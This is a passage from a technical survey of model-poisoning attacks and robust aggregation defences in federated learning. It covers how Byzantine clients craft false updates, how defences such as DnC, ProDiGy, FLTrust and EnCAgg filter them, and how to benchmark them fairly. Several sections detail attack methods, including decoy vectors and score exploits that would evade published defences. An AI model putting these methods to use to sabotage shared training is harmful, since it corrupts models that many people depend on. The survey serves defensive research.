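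On Purchase, the model failed even though Multi-Krum kept only about a third of the false updates. The attacker's choice of scale matters against rules like Multi-Krum, which discard whole updates. When the attacker replaced its carefully chosen scale with a factor of 100,000, the attack worked just as well against the median and trimmed mean but much worse against Multi-Krum.

### Why the uninformed attack can win

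These results don't contradict the containment argument, because an attacker who sees all the honest updates could also pick a random sign vector and run PoisonedFL. That attacker's best attack on Multi-Krum in the MNIST setting therefore raises the error to at least 75.3%, so the informed attacks that reached 6.8% were far from the best possible.

Seeing the honest updates helps an attacker within a round, but over thousands of rounds a steady direction can help more than an accurate one. None of these experiments combined the two by giving PoisonedFL the honest updates, which it could use, for example, to measure exactly how far a false update could go before Multi-Krum dropped it. How much this knowledge would add to the attack has not been measured.

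The supplement tests an intermediate level of knowledge. The attacker waits for 40 clean rounds, reconstructs artificial training images from the global models, gives 50 of them to each fake client, and trains on them to produce stand-ins for the honest updates. Against the trimmed mean on MNIST, Fang and colleagues' attack raised the error from 2.1% to 5.5% with the stand-ins and to 5.7% with the real updates. Against the median, it raised the error from 4.7% to 8.4% with the real updates but left it unchanged with the stand-ins. MNIST images are easy to reconstruct, so these conditions favour the method.

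PoisonedFL's results may also depend on the setting. When *XFED* (2026) reran the attack against Multi-Krum, it lowered accuracy by only 4.7 points on MNIST and 3.5 on CIFAR-10, though it still lowered accuracy by 50.9 points against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10. Shorter training is a likely reason for the difference from the original results, since the CIFAR-10 runs lasted 255 rounds in *XFED* and 10,000 in the PoisonedFL paper. PoisonedFL needs 50 rounds to check its progress and relies on accumulation, so it has little time to work in 255 rounds.

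### Attackers who cannot talk to each other

All the attackers so far pool what their clients know. *XFED* studies non-collusive attacks, which it defines as attacks whose clients may carry the same code and have the same goal but share nothing they learn during training. This would happen if malware had infected many phones and its operator never contacted them again. PoisonedFL would also fit the definition if the malware contained the sign vector and every client received every global model.

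In the stronger version of the XFED attack, each client computes its own honest update and subtracts a vector of length μ that points in the same direction. The client then sends a shortened update if μ is smaller than the length of the honest update, or a reversed one if μ is larger.

The client sets μ from all past changes to the global model. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the changes' typical distance from that median. μ is the length of the resulting vector. The idea is that the server's steps show roughly how far an accepted update can go.

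In the million-parameter example, suppose each of the ten Byzantine clients knows only its own update, reverses it and shortens it by a tenth. Each false update has its own noise, almost as large as the noise in an honest one, so its distance from the others looks normal. Multi-Krum keeps all ten along with 30 honest updates, and the step along the honest direction falls from 0.10 to 0.05, which halves the speed of training. An attacker who averaged the ten clients' updates first could cut the step to 0.02, and one who saw all 40 honest updates could reverse it to −0.03.

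*XFED* compares this attack with ones whose clients pool their updates, which gives them partial rather than full knowledge. On MNIST with 20% of clients Byzantine, the impacts in percentage points were as follows.

| Rule | XFED, no communication | Fang and colleagues' attack | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 10.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
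| Median | 12.2 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 12.5 |

Pooling added six points to the damage against the trimmed mean and little or nothing against Multi-Krum. Against FLAME, a defence that groups clients by the angles between their models, XFED caused a loss of 79.2 points and Min-Max 34.1. XFED's clients may benefit from working alone, because colluding clients send identical updates, which form a conspicuous group.

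*XFED* assumes that the server sends every global model to every client. If the server picks 1% of phones each round and sends the model only to those, each phone receives about one model in a hundred. It couldn't compute the change from one round to the next without information from other phones, which the definition forbids.

### Knowledge when clients add noise

Wang and colleagues compare three attackers under local differential privacy, and their labels differ from those of Fang and colleagues. The attacker with "global" knowledge intercepts the honest clients' noisy reports. The one with "partial" knowledge knows only the numbers of honest and Byzantine clients, and the one with "local" knowledge doesn't know those numbers.

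Under plain averaging, the two numbers that partial knowledge adds make attacks much stronger. In one test on Fashion-MNIST, 20 clients, two of them Byzantine, added noise to their gradients. The error was 22.4% without an attack and 40.0% when the Byzantine clients sent random vectors. With local knowledge, the Byzantine clients trained their models to increase the loss, which raised the error to 55.9%. With partial knowledge, they raised it to 90.0%, the same as random guessing. They chose a bad target model, trained once normally to estimate an honest client's update, and substituted that estimate for the honest updates in Blanchard and colleagues' formula for steering a weighted sum, so they didn't need to intercept any updates.

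A robust rule removes that advantage. With three Byzantine clients out of 20, the formula places the false update 20/3 (nearly seven) times as far from the estimate as the target is. Multi-Krum discarded such updates, and the error stayed at 22.3%. The attacker with local knowledge did more damage, with an error of 30.6%, because its updates were less extreme.

Intercepted honest reports help Wang and colleagues' strongest attacker, which finds their geometric median and trains a harmful model from there. After each step, it pulls the model back so that it is no farther from the median than the nearest honest report. At the same share of Byzantine clients, the error under Multi-Krum rose above 60%. Unlike the other two attackers, this one also knows the aggregation rule and designs its updates around it, so the reports account for only part of the gain.

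Even this attacker did not always do more damage than one sending random reports. In a test on CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, where clients could report only one of two permitted values per parameter, random reports lowered the model's accuracy to 12.7%, while the attack built on the intercepted reports lowered it only to 17.3%.

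## How to compare defences under these attacks

Most papers that propose a defence test it against a few published attacks and report the remaining accuracy. Raj, Gupta and colleagues note in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) that these papers use different datasets, data splits, attack settings and metrics, which makes their methods hard to compare. Using one dataset and one attack would make the figures comparable, but the resulting ranking of defences could still be wrong.

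### A ranking that reverses

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested seven rules on CIFAR-10 with the AlexNet neural network. Ten of the 50 clients were Byzantine, and the attacker saw every honest update. For each rule, the table gives the accuracy without an attack, the points lost under three of the five attacks, the average loss over all five, and the accuracy under the worst attack. The two attacks not listed separately are Min-Max and Min-Sum.

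| Rule | No attack | Fang and colleagues' attack | *A Little Is Enough* | Tailored attack | Average loss | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFA | 66.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 47.0 | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| Fang-trimmed-mean | 66.8 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 56.3 | 27.2 | 10.5 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 12.3 | 33.8 | 45.6 | 34.3 | 21.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 12.6 | 20.5 | 36.8 | 25.7 | 30.8 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 40.9 | 29.8 | 24.6 |
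| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 15.8 | 22.8 | 45.8 | 31.9 | 21.9 |
| Krum | 53.5 | 21.8 | 9.9 | 43.6 | 24.6 | 9.9 |

Under adaptive federated averaging (AFA), the server drops updates that make an unusual angle with a weighted average of all updates, and gives the clients that sent them less weight in later rounds. Fang-trimmed-mean is the trimmed-mean version of Fang and colleagues' defence that removes updates based on their effect on validation data.

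These two rules had the smallest losses of the seven under Fang and colleagues' attack, *A Little Is Enough* and Min-Sum, but the two largest under the tailored attack. Checking the result of one of the first three attacks against another would not have revealed this weakness.

The older attack did little harm to AFA, probably because it attacks AFA with the search designed for Krum, which uses distances rather than angles. The tailored attack runs AFA itself and searches for the largest shift at which AFA still keeps the false updates.

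AFA also has the smallest average loss, so averaging over the attacks would have hidden the problem. An average describes an attacker who picks an attack at random, but a real attacker would pick whichever works best.

It is also better to compare defences by the accuracy that remains under attack than by the attack impact, which ignores where each defence started. Krum's worst loss of accuracy is the third smallest, but it ends with the lowest accuracy because it started 12 to 14 points behind the others.

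On Purchase and MNIST, however, the same attacks reduced accuracy less under AFA than under any of the other six rules, by at most 3.4 and 2.5 points respectively.

### Fix the attacker, then vary the attack

A sound comparison starts by fixing the threat model, so that every defence faces the same attacker. The researcher sets n and f, and decides whether the attacker sees the honest updates, the aggregation rule and the server's random choices. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, DnC, uses a random sample of the parameters to detect suspicious updates. Their attacker knows how DnC works but not which parameters the server will draw, which is a reasonable assumption for any randomised defence.

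The next step is to run several kinds of attack, because defences check for different things. These should include attacks that hide within the spread of honest updates, reverse the direction of learning, build up over many rounds, or copy an honest client. They should also include blind attacks, which can succeed where more sophisticated ones fail. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) tested a blind attack in which Byzantine clients reverse the sign of their gradients while training. On Fashion-MNIST, when each client sent a single gradient, the attack had almost no effect on six robust rules, even with 30% Byzantine clients. When clients took 20 training steps before sending an update, 15% Byzantine clients were enough to break four of the six.

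### Tune the strength against each defence

As inner product manipulation showed against Krum and the median, the most harmful strength differs from rule to rule.

In the seven-client example, the honest values run from 0.8 to 1.2 and average 1.0. Suppose both Byzantine clients send 1.0 minus some shift. With a shift of 0.2 or 0.3, Krum returns 0.8 and the median returns 0.9, so Krum's worst error is twice as large. With a shift of 0.1 or 0.5, both rules return 0.9, so a researcher who tried only those two shifts would conclude that the rules are equally good.

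A published formula cannot replace this search. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set the strength z of *A Little Is Enough* using the attack's client-count formula. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over the defences they tested was 70.1% under this attack and 71.2% without an attack. They conclude that z needs tuning by hand.

The search should compare attack strengths by the model's accuracy at the end of a full training run, because the damage in one round poorly predicts the final damage.

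### Attack the defence itself

The last attack on the list has to be an adaptive one, designed against the defence under test by someone who knows how it works, because the other attacks were all designed against something else. Against DnC on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the best attack not designed for it lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's adaptive attack lowered it by 6.1.

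The defence SignGuard groups updates by their proportions of positive and negative signs. Li and colleagues found that it stopped *A Little Is Enough* and Min-Max, but was vulnerable when they changed the attacks so that the false updates kept the expected proportion of positive signs.

Researchers who propose a defence usually have to write the attack that targets it, and they have little reason to make that attack strong. One check is to raise f, the number of malicious clients. A rule that relies on an honest majority must fail as f approaches half of n, the total number of clients, so if its accuracy hardly changes, the attacks are probably too weak. Zhang and colleagues raised the malicious share from 10% to 48% in a test on MNIST. Accuracy fell by about 35 points with Krum but only by about one point with DnC. Their attacks were random noise, sign reversal and Fang and colleagues' attack,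 none of which targets DnC, so its stable accuracy may be due as much to the choice of attacks as to the defence.

### Score the worst case and the clean case

Each defence then gets one score for its lowest accuracy over all attacks and strengths, and another for its accuracy when nobody attacks. The second score matters because a server could withstand every attack by never changing its model. An operator who expects few attackers may reasonably prefer a rule that is much more accurate without attacks, even if its worst-case accuracy is slightly lower.

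Testing a defence against more attacks can lower its worst score but never raise it, so a worst score of 60% against three attacks does not show that a defence is better than one whose worst score is 55% against ten.

The lowest accuracy across several attacks is also partly due to chance. Suppose ten attacks are equally harmful and accuracy varies by chance between runs with a standard deviation of two points. The lowest of the ten results will be about three points too low on average. To correct for this, the researcher can find the worst attack, rerun it with new random seeds, and report only the new runs.

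### How benchmarks supply full knowledge

In a simulation, all clients run in one program, so the honest updates are already in memory and the researcher only has to pass them to the attack.

In ByzFL, an attack is a function that takes the honest updates and returns a false one. In an example from González and colleagues, three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and a Byzantine client sends their average with the sign reversed. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest value of each parameter, returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), 1.5 below the honest average in every parameter. ByzFL also has tuned versions of inner product manipulation and *A Little Is Enough*. In every round, these test a grid of strengths against the server's rule and use the one that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest average. The attacker therefore uses both the honest updates and the rule,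 but optimises the attack only one round at a time.

ByzFL records the highest test accuracy that a rule reaches under each attack and scores the rule by the lowest of these figures. In González and colleagues' example, with ten honest clients, two Byzantine ones and data that differed greatly between clients, the trimmed mean performed well against the tuned version of *A Little Is Enough* but badly under the other two attacks.

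Blades calls the attack after all clients have finished training in a round, and lets it read the honest updates but not change them. Researchers list attack strengths in a configuration file, and Blades runs a complete training for each one, so they can choose the strength by final accuracy. One sample file combines zero or five Byzantine clients with two aggregation rules and three attack settings (label flipping, and inner product manipulation at two strengths), which makes 12 runs. In about 1,500 runs on three datasets, Li and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the dataset, the defence and the number of training steps that clients take. They conclude that earlier papers may have overrated their defences. DnC and SignGuard, for example, had been tested only with clients that send single gradients. When clients took 20 steps, DnC failed on Fashion-MNIST with only 5% of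 clients reversing their gradients.

*SoK* has the widest coverage, with 15 attacks, 17 defences and 2,040 settings. Eight of the attacks are untargeted, and seven poison data or plant backdoors. It averages each attack's results over the defences and each defence's results over the attacks. On CIFAR-10, random noise and Fang and colleagues' attack did the most damage, leaving average accuracies of 50.3% and 50.5%, while Min-Max and Min-Sum left 65.7%. Zhang and colleagues say that noise and sign reversal mainly hurt defences that lack robust statistics, so the average doesn't show that noise is the main threat to an operator who uses the median. The attackers also differ in what they know. As the paper describes it, Fang and colleagues' attack uses only the Byzantine clients' own updates, while Min-Max uses all the honest ones.

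### Choices that change the result

Two researchers can follow the same procedure and still rank defences differently, because the procedure leaves some choices to them.

**The server's estimate of f.** Unlike the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan need an estimate of f. In a simulation, the researcher knows f and usually gives it to the server, which helps these rules. Chen and colleagues proved bounds for a server that misjudges f and also measured the effect. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and the trimmed mean. Each client got a random mix of classes, and a smaller value of the parameter α made the mixes differ more. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

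| Server prepares for | No Byzantine clients, α = 0.1 | No Byzantine clients, α = 1 | Four Byzantine clients, α = 0.1 | Four Byzantine clients, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 78.8 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 76.8 | 11.5 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 54.6 | 74.2 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 75.0 | 43.7 | 72.5 |

Underestimating the number of malicious clients by one ruins the model, while overestimating it lowers accuracy only a little when clients hold similar data but by up to 22 points when they don't.

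The Byzantine clients in this test sent only random noise. If the noise is far larger than the honest values, a server that trims three values at each end lets a false value through only where all four false values fall on the same side, which happens for one parameter in eight. A full-knowledge attacker would put all four on the same side every time. The test therefore probably understates the damage from guessing too low, and it does not measure how much damage guessing too high does under a crafted attack.

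A ranking of defences at one share of Byzantine clients may not hold at another. Under *A Little Is Enough* on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that the median's accuracy fell from 69.4% with 10% Byzantine clients to 27.9% with 20%, while the trimmed mean's fell only from 86.0% to 66.7%. Plotting accuracy over several shares shows where each rule starts to fail.

**Heterogeneity.** The ranking of defences can change with how similar the clients' data are. In *SoK*, when clients on CIFAR-10 held similar data and sent single gradients, DnC averaged 75.2% under the untargeted attacks and the median 71.4%. At α = 0.5, DnC fell to 52.3% and the median to 61.0%. Describing data only as "heterogeneous" is not enough, since Chen and colleagues' results at α = 1 are much closer to those for similar data than to those at α = 0.1.

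**Client sampling.** Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack did more damage to the trimmed mean than to Multi-Krum when all 50 clients took part in every round, but less when the server picked ten per round. Li and colleagues have every client take part because a random selection can contain a Byzantine majority. Full participation makes the comparison cleaner, but the results then apply better to hospitals than to phones.

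**Momentum.** Li and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 under the *A Little Is Enough* attack, with 20% Byzantine clients. They compared training without momentum, with the server averaging its past aggregates, and with each client averaging its past gradients. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | No momentum | Server momentum | Client momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 73.5 | 59.9 | 85.9 |
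| DnC | 68.6 | 50.0 | 83.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 66.7 | 41.3 | 81.7 |
| Median | 27.9 | 14.3 | 52.2 |

Client momentum gives a defence an advantage of 12 to 24 points over one without it, whatever its aggregation rule. Measuring what the rule itself contributes therefore requires running every rule with the same momentum.

The plain mean comes first in all three columns, as it did in Baruch and colleagues' tests, so ranking defences by this attack alone would put the least robust rule on top.

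A defence's learning rate and clipping limit affect the result as much as its aggregation rule does. Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate for some defences on heterogeneous data because strict filtering slowed training. FoolsGold did not run on CIFAR-10 because its settings did not carry over.

If a researcher tunes a defence against the same attacks used to test it, the score will be too high, because a server doesn't know which attack is coming. If they tune it only on clean data, the score will be too low, because the clipping limit that works best without an attack is often so loose that the server clips nothing and just takes the mean. A fair compromise is to tune every defence with equal effort on clean data and a few practice attacks, then freeze its settings before the attacker starts its search.

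Some failures have little to do with the aggregation rule. On Fashion-MNIST, random noise from 10% of clients broke four of the six rules Li and colleagues tested, partly because the honest clients' gradients grew out of control. Limiting the length of the gradients, or adding a layer that normalises the network's internal values, made training more stable.

**Best-round or last-round accuracy.** Shejwalkar and Houmansadr score each run by the model that does best on validation data, and ByzFL uses the highest test accuracy in the run. Under either score, a defence that reaches 65% and then collapses to 10% ranks above one that stays at 60%. As with the best-round scores in *Back to the Drawing Board*, this ranking is fair only if the server notices the collapse and goes back to the earlier model. Picking the round by test accuracy is even more lenient, since no server has the test set.

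Li and colleagues' figures for the median vary widely between random seeds. The 27.9% in the momentum table has a spread of 10.7 points, while most of the other figures without momentum vary by less than one point. When some runs collapse and others don't, the average doesn't describe any of them. Three seeds are enough to tell 82% from 52%, but not to separate two defences that are two points apart. Using the same starting models and data splits for every defence removes some of the noise.

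### What a defence paper should report

High accuracy under one fixed attack is weak evidence that a defence works. The attack may have been designed against a different aggregation rule or run at the wrong strength, or the server may have rarely picked the attacker's clients. Low accuracy is more informative, because one successful attack proves that the defence can fail in that setting.

To let readers tell these cases apart, a paper on a new defence should give:

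- what the attacker knows, and what the server knows about f;
- the accuracy of every rule, including the plain mean, without an attack and under each attack separately, for several values of f and at least two levels of heterogeneity;
- the strengths tried for each attack, and which one did the most damage to each defence;
- the adaptive attack, with its code and the variants that failed;
- the accuracy in the last round as well as the best one, for every seed.

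This takes a lot of computing, but searching for the worst cases with one seed reduces it. With seven rules, five attacks, five strengths and three seeds, a full grid takes 525 runs, plus 21 without an attack. Searching with one seed takes 175 runs across all seven rules. Repeating each rule's worst case with three new seeds adds 21 runs, and the runs without an attack add another 21, for a total of 217 at each value of f and level of heterogeneity.

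## How defences have fared

Most recent defences try to detect false updates that distance checks alone miss. Some look for the direction of the attackers' shared shift or signs of coordination, and others check updates against data or clients the server trusts.

### Finding the direction of the attack

In the million-parameter example, where ten of the 50 clients turned Multi-Krum's step from 0.10 to −0.15, a server that knew the honest direction would have caught them. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), estimates a suspicious direction from the updates themselves:

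1. The server picks a random sample of the parameters (10,000 in the experiments), because the calculation is too costly on all of them.
2. It subtracts the average of the updates and finds the direction v along which they vary most.
3. It scores each update by its squared distance from the average along v.
4. It drops the f updates with the highest scores and averages the rest.

The server can repeat this with new samples and keep only the updates that survive every time, although in the experiments it sampled once.

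The method works because the attackers all shift their updates in the same direction, so the effects add up. In the example, the ten false updates create about eight times as much variance along that direction as the honest noise creates along any other, so v points in the direction of the attack. To avoid being filtered out, the attackers have to cut their shift to about a third of its size. DnC's step is then about 0.02, so training is slow but still moves the right way.

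The filter should do better than this under the paper's theorem, which guarantees that it can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the Byzantine share and σ² is an upper bound on the variance in any direction. In the example that is a distance of 0.0055, about a sixtieth of the shift that escapes the filter. The theorem assumes the direction of greatest variance is known, but a real server has to estimate it from 50 noisy updates.

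When 20% of clients were Byzantine, clients held similar data and the attacker saw every honest update, DnC lost at most 6.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet. Multi-Krum, the best of the older rules, lost up to 36.8 points. With VGG11, the figures were 6.3 and 32.5. DnC's advantage was smaller on Purchase and MNIST. The paper's summary compares DnC with the median on those datasets, but AFA did better than the median on both. DnC's worst-case accuracy was 90.2% on Purchase, against 88.3% for AFA, and 94.3% on MNIST, against 94.0% for AFA.

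The attack designed against DnC did the most damage in all four tests. It searches for the largest shift at which DnC keeps all f false updates, and all the Byzantine clients send the same vector.

The ten malicious clients could do more damage by splitting up. Suppose one sends a decoy, an enormous vector at right angles to the attack, and the other nine send the full shift. The decoy creates the greatest variance, so v points at it. DnC drops the decoy and the nine updates that score next highest along v, and a fully informed attacker can make sure that those nine are honest. The server then averages nine false updates with 31 honest ones, and the step is −0.125. Resampling the parameters doesn't help, because the decoy dominates every sample. A server could prevent this by first capping the length of every update, or by removing a few updates at a time and recomputing v, but DnC as published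 does neither.

DnC also depends on honest clients having similar data. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost on FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset, where accuracy without an attack was 86.6%. The last two columns show the losses with bucketing added.

| Attack | DnC, honest updates known | Unknown | With bucketing: known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack tailored to an older rule | 48.1 | 12.7 | 79.3 | 77.5 |
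| Min-Max | 13.8 | 9.3 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
| Min-Sum | 79.3 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 43.4 |
| Adaptive | 78.6 | 10.2 | 77.6 | 70.6 |

Seeing the honest updates added 67.6 points to the damage Min-Sum did against DnC, far more than it added against any older rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the failure to honest updates that don't point in a single direction. The greatest variance may then come from differences between writers, in which case DnC drops unusual writers and misses a well-placed attack. An attacker needs to see the honest updates to place the attack well. Bucketing, which helped Krum and the median, made DnC much worse against attackers who could not see the honest updates.

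DnC also broke down in the *Blades* benchmark when clients trained for many steps, and it did worse than the median in *SoK* when clients held different data.

### Averaging neighbours first

Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of its n − f closest updates, including itself, before applying the usual aggregation rule. In the seven-client example with two values of −100, the five values closest to each honest value are the honest ones, so all five become 1.0 and Krum returns exactly 1.0 instead of 0.9. If the two Byzantine clients instead send 0.81, the value that defeated Krum without mixing, mixing raises Krum's answer only to 0.864.

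*Fixing by Mixing* introduced the method to improve guarantees for heterogeneous data. A false update can enter an honest client's group only by taking the place of an honest update that lies at least as far away. Swapping one for the other moves the group's sum by at most twice that honest update's distance, and at most f such swaps can happen. If yᵢ is client i's update after mixing and x̄ is the honest average before it, squaring and averaging over the honest clients gives

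average of ‖yᵢ − x̄‖² ≤ 8f/(n − f) · average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖².

With mixing, a rule with robustness coefficient κ has a coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). The first factor goes to zero as the Byzantine share does, whereas Krum's own coefficient does not, because Krum always relies on a single client's update. With one Byzantine client among 100, the factor is 0.08. With 20 it is 2, so mixing weakens the proven bound, which is why Krum with mixing came last in the earlier table of bounds.

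Experiments show a similar dependence on f. *ProDiGy* tested several rules with mixing on CIFAR-10, using 20 clients whose data differed strongly. The attacker saw the honest updates, ran *A Little Is Enough* and tuned its strength to the server's rule. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Byzantine clients | 8f/(n − f) | Mixing + median | Mixing + Krum | ProDiGy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 51.3 | 50.1 | 69.9 |
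| 4 | 2.0 | 32.0 | 29.4 | 68.5 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 17.5 | 13.8 | 61.9 |

Mixing was not enough on its own when clients held similar data, either. With three Byzantine clients out of ten, the median, trimmed mean and Krum all fell to the accuracy of random guessing if clients sent single gradients without momentum. With client momentum and ten training steps per round, their accuracy stayed at about 80%.

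### Looking for signs of coordination

ProDiGy, the last column of the table, penalises updates that are too similar. The server multiplies two scores for each client. The first is high if the client's update is close to the others, but it ignores the f − 1 nearest neighbours, so colluding clients cannot raise it by sending similar updates. The second is the spread of the f closest updates, including the client's own, divided by the length of their average. If both Byzantine clients in the seven-client example send 0.81, that spread is zero, so the product of their scores is also zero. The server drops the f clients with the lowest products and averages the remaining updates, weighted by those products.

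*ProDiGy* reports tests on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST with 10 to 100 clients, 10–30% of them Byzantine. The attacks were *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation, both with tuned strengths, plus flipped labels and reversed gradients. On FEMNIST with 100 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, ProDiGy's worst accuracy was 79.2%, while the other defences' worst accuracies were all below 23%.

ProDiGy's weakest results came under reversed gradients, a blind attack. With 20 clients on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 46.5% and then 36.9% as the number of malicious clients rose from two to six, about ten points below the median with mixing. On FEMNIST, when clients used momentum, the plain mean resisted this attack better than any defence.

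None of the attacks exploits the scores themselves, though the second score is vulnerable. Suppose the two Byzantine clients in the seven-client example send 0.0100 and −0.0099. Their average is almost zero, so dividing by its length makes their scores very large. ProDiGy then returns about 0.01 when the honest average is 1.0, and the parameter hardly changes. This attack requires almost no knowledge of the honest updates. No one has reported trying it on a real model.

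*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* introduces CRAFT, which looks for regularity in updates through the effects of compression. Clients compress their updates to save bandwidth. The server decompresses them, rescales each parameter by its median and typical deviation, and compresses them again. It then records five numbers per client: three measures of what the compression lost, the change in the share of near-zero values, and how far the update shrank. After rescaling, a false update from *A Little Is Enough* has roughly the same value in every parameter, unlike an honest update, so the two probably compress differently.

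The server finds the client whose five numbers lie closest to those of a majority, and gives the others less weight the further they are from that client. A client at the edge of the majority has a weight of 0.06, and one twice as far away has 0.004. The server then takes a weighted median of the updates. It does not need the value of f, but f must be below n/2.

The tests used 25 clients with similar data, nine of them Byzantine (36%). The table gives each aggregation rule's lowest accuracy, in per cent, across six attacks, including PoisonedFL.

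| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Median | 10.0 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Krum | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Bulyan | 10.1 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| DnC | 51.3 | 80.3 | 81.8 |
| CRAFT | 54.1 | 82.9 | 81.1 |

DnC was the best rule in eight of the 18 combinations of data and attack, and CRAFT was best in seven. DnC was given the exact value of f, the number of malicious clients. The attack strengths were fixed, with z = 1 for *A Little Is Enough* and ε = 10 for inner product manipulation. In earlier work, Krum had withstood ε = 10 but failed at smaller values.

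CRAFT was also tested against an adaptive version of inner product manipulation, in which the attacker runs the whole defence and picks the strength that moves the result furthest. Over 50 rounds, this was only slightly more effective than the standard attack on CIFAR-10 and Purchase, and somewhat more effective on Fashion-MNIST. This attacker varies only the strength. One that also added honest-looking noise to each false update would target the five numbers directly, but would have less room for its shift.

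### Trusted data and trusted clients

A server that has some clean data can compute an honest update direction itself, without inferring it from the clients. In FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed in 2021, the server trains on a small clean dataset each round to get its own update. It weights each client by the cosine similarity between the client's update and the server's, gives zero weight to clients with a negative similarity, and rescales every client update to the length of the server's. The method does not need a majority of clients to be honest.

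In the million-parameter example, the backward-pointing false updates have a similarity of about −0.1 with the server's update and get no weight. But honest updates are mostly noise, so their similarity is only about 0.01. An attacker who knows the honest direction can send a vector with 0.3 of its length along that direction and the rest in a harmful one. Its similarity is 0.03, so the server gives it three times the weight of an honest update.

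*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that FLTrust was similarly weak against subtle attacks. The experiments used CIFAR-10, 20 clients and attackers with only partial knowledge. Under UA-FedRec, a forceful attack originally built for news recommendation, FLTrust kept 80.1% accuracy with 10% Byzantine clients and 79.4% with 60%, almost the same as without an attack. At the same two proportions, its accuracy was 56.5% and 20.2% under *A Little Is Enough*, and 53.4% and 19.0% under Min-Max.

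Assuming that the server has clean data is also demanding. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *PoiSAFL* that defences that evaluate clients' models on server data typically need that data to have the same distribution as the clients' data. Operators often turn to federated learning because they cannot collect such data. If the server's sample lacks some groups of clients, honest updates from those groups will look wrong to the defence.

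A careful attacker can also get past checks of performance on clean data. PoiSAFL targets systems in which the server aggregates the fastest clients' updates without waiting for the rest, so honest models differ more than usual. The attacker first trains a harmful model by inverting the loss. It then trains the models it will send on both the harmful model's outputs and the correct labels, so that their loss and confidence look normal. The attacker also scales them to a normal distance from honest models. Pang and colleagues report that this defeats defences based on similarity, performance and the certainty of a model's predictions.

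EnCAgg relies on at least two trusted clients, known to be honest, instead of trusted data. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, then groups nearby points, using the distance between two trusted clients as the radius. It keeps the group nearest the trusted clients. A small generator network then places artificial points at the edge of this group so that isolated honest updates can join it in a second pass. The server averages the full updates of the clients that remain.

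EnCAgg withstood the same three attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MIND (a news-recommendation dataset), with both 10% and 60% Byzantine clients. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 80.4% and 81.9%, compared with 81.6% without an attack. It was also tested against an adaptive attack with full knowledge, in which the attacker keeps its updates close to the honest group in the two visible dimensions and hides the harmful changes in all the others.

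Accuracy under this attack was 97.5% with 10% Byzantine clients and 94.7% with 60%, which fits MNIST. But the attack was weak, since the plain mean still reached 73.1% with 60% Byzantine clients, whereas UA-FedRec had reduced it to 12.7% on MNIST. As with DnC, a large hidden shift would create variance and become one of the two visible directions. The decoy trick might get round this, because two enormous vectors would take up both directions and leave the other false updates undetected.

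### Learning the weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, optimise each client's weight alongside the model. In each round of their method, FedLAW, clients send their gradients, the server takes a trial step, and the clients report their loss and gradient at the trial model. A client's weight rises if its first gradient agrees with the weighted average of the new gradients, and falls if its loss is high. The server sets all but a fixed number of weights to zero and caps the rest.

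The guarantee requires n ≥ 2f + 2. It also requires that no false update be longer than the longest honest one, a limit the server can enforce by clipping. The error, which grows with √d, must be smaller than the true gradient. If the noise in the million-parameter example comes from differences between clients, the proven error bound is at least 9 while the gradient has length 0.1, so the guarantee does not apply.

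The FedLAW experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 200 clients, 10–40% of them Byzantine, and moderately or strongly heterogeneous data. On CIFAR-10 with 40% Byzantine clients that flipped labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy and Bulyan, the best alternative, reached 62.2%. With stronger heterogeneity and reversed gradients, FedLAW led 59.4% to 56.2%. It only matched the strongest alternatives under *A Little Is Enough*, the one attack of the five that keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones. Parsa and colleagues prove a separate result for clients that lie about their loss, but the main experiments include no attack aimed at the weights.

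### Which results rest on fixed attacks

| Defence | What the server must know | Byzantine share tested | Attack built against it in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnC | f | 20% | Yes, with identical false updates |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | f | 10–30% | No, but tuned strengths |
| ProDiGy | f | 10–30% | No, but tuned strengths |
| CRAFT | That most clients are honest | 36% | Yes, but only its strength adapts |
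| FLTrust | Clean data | 10% and 60% | No |
| EnCAgg | Some honest clients | 10% and 60% | Yes |
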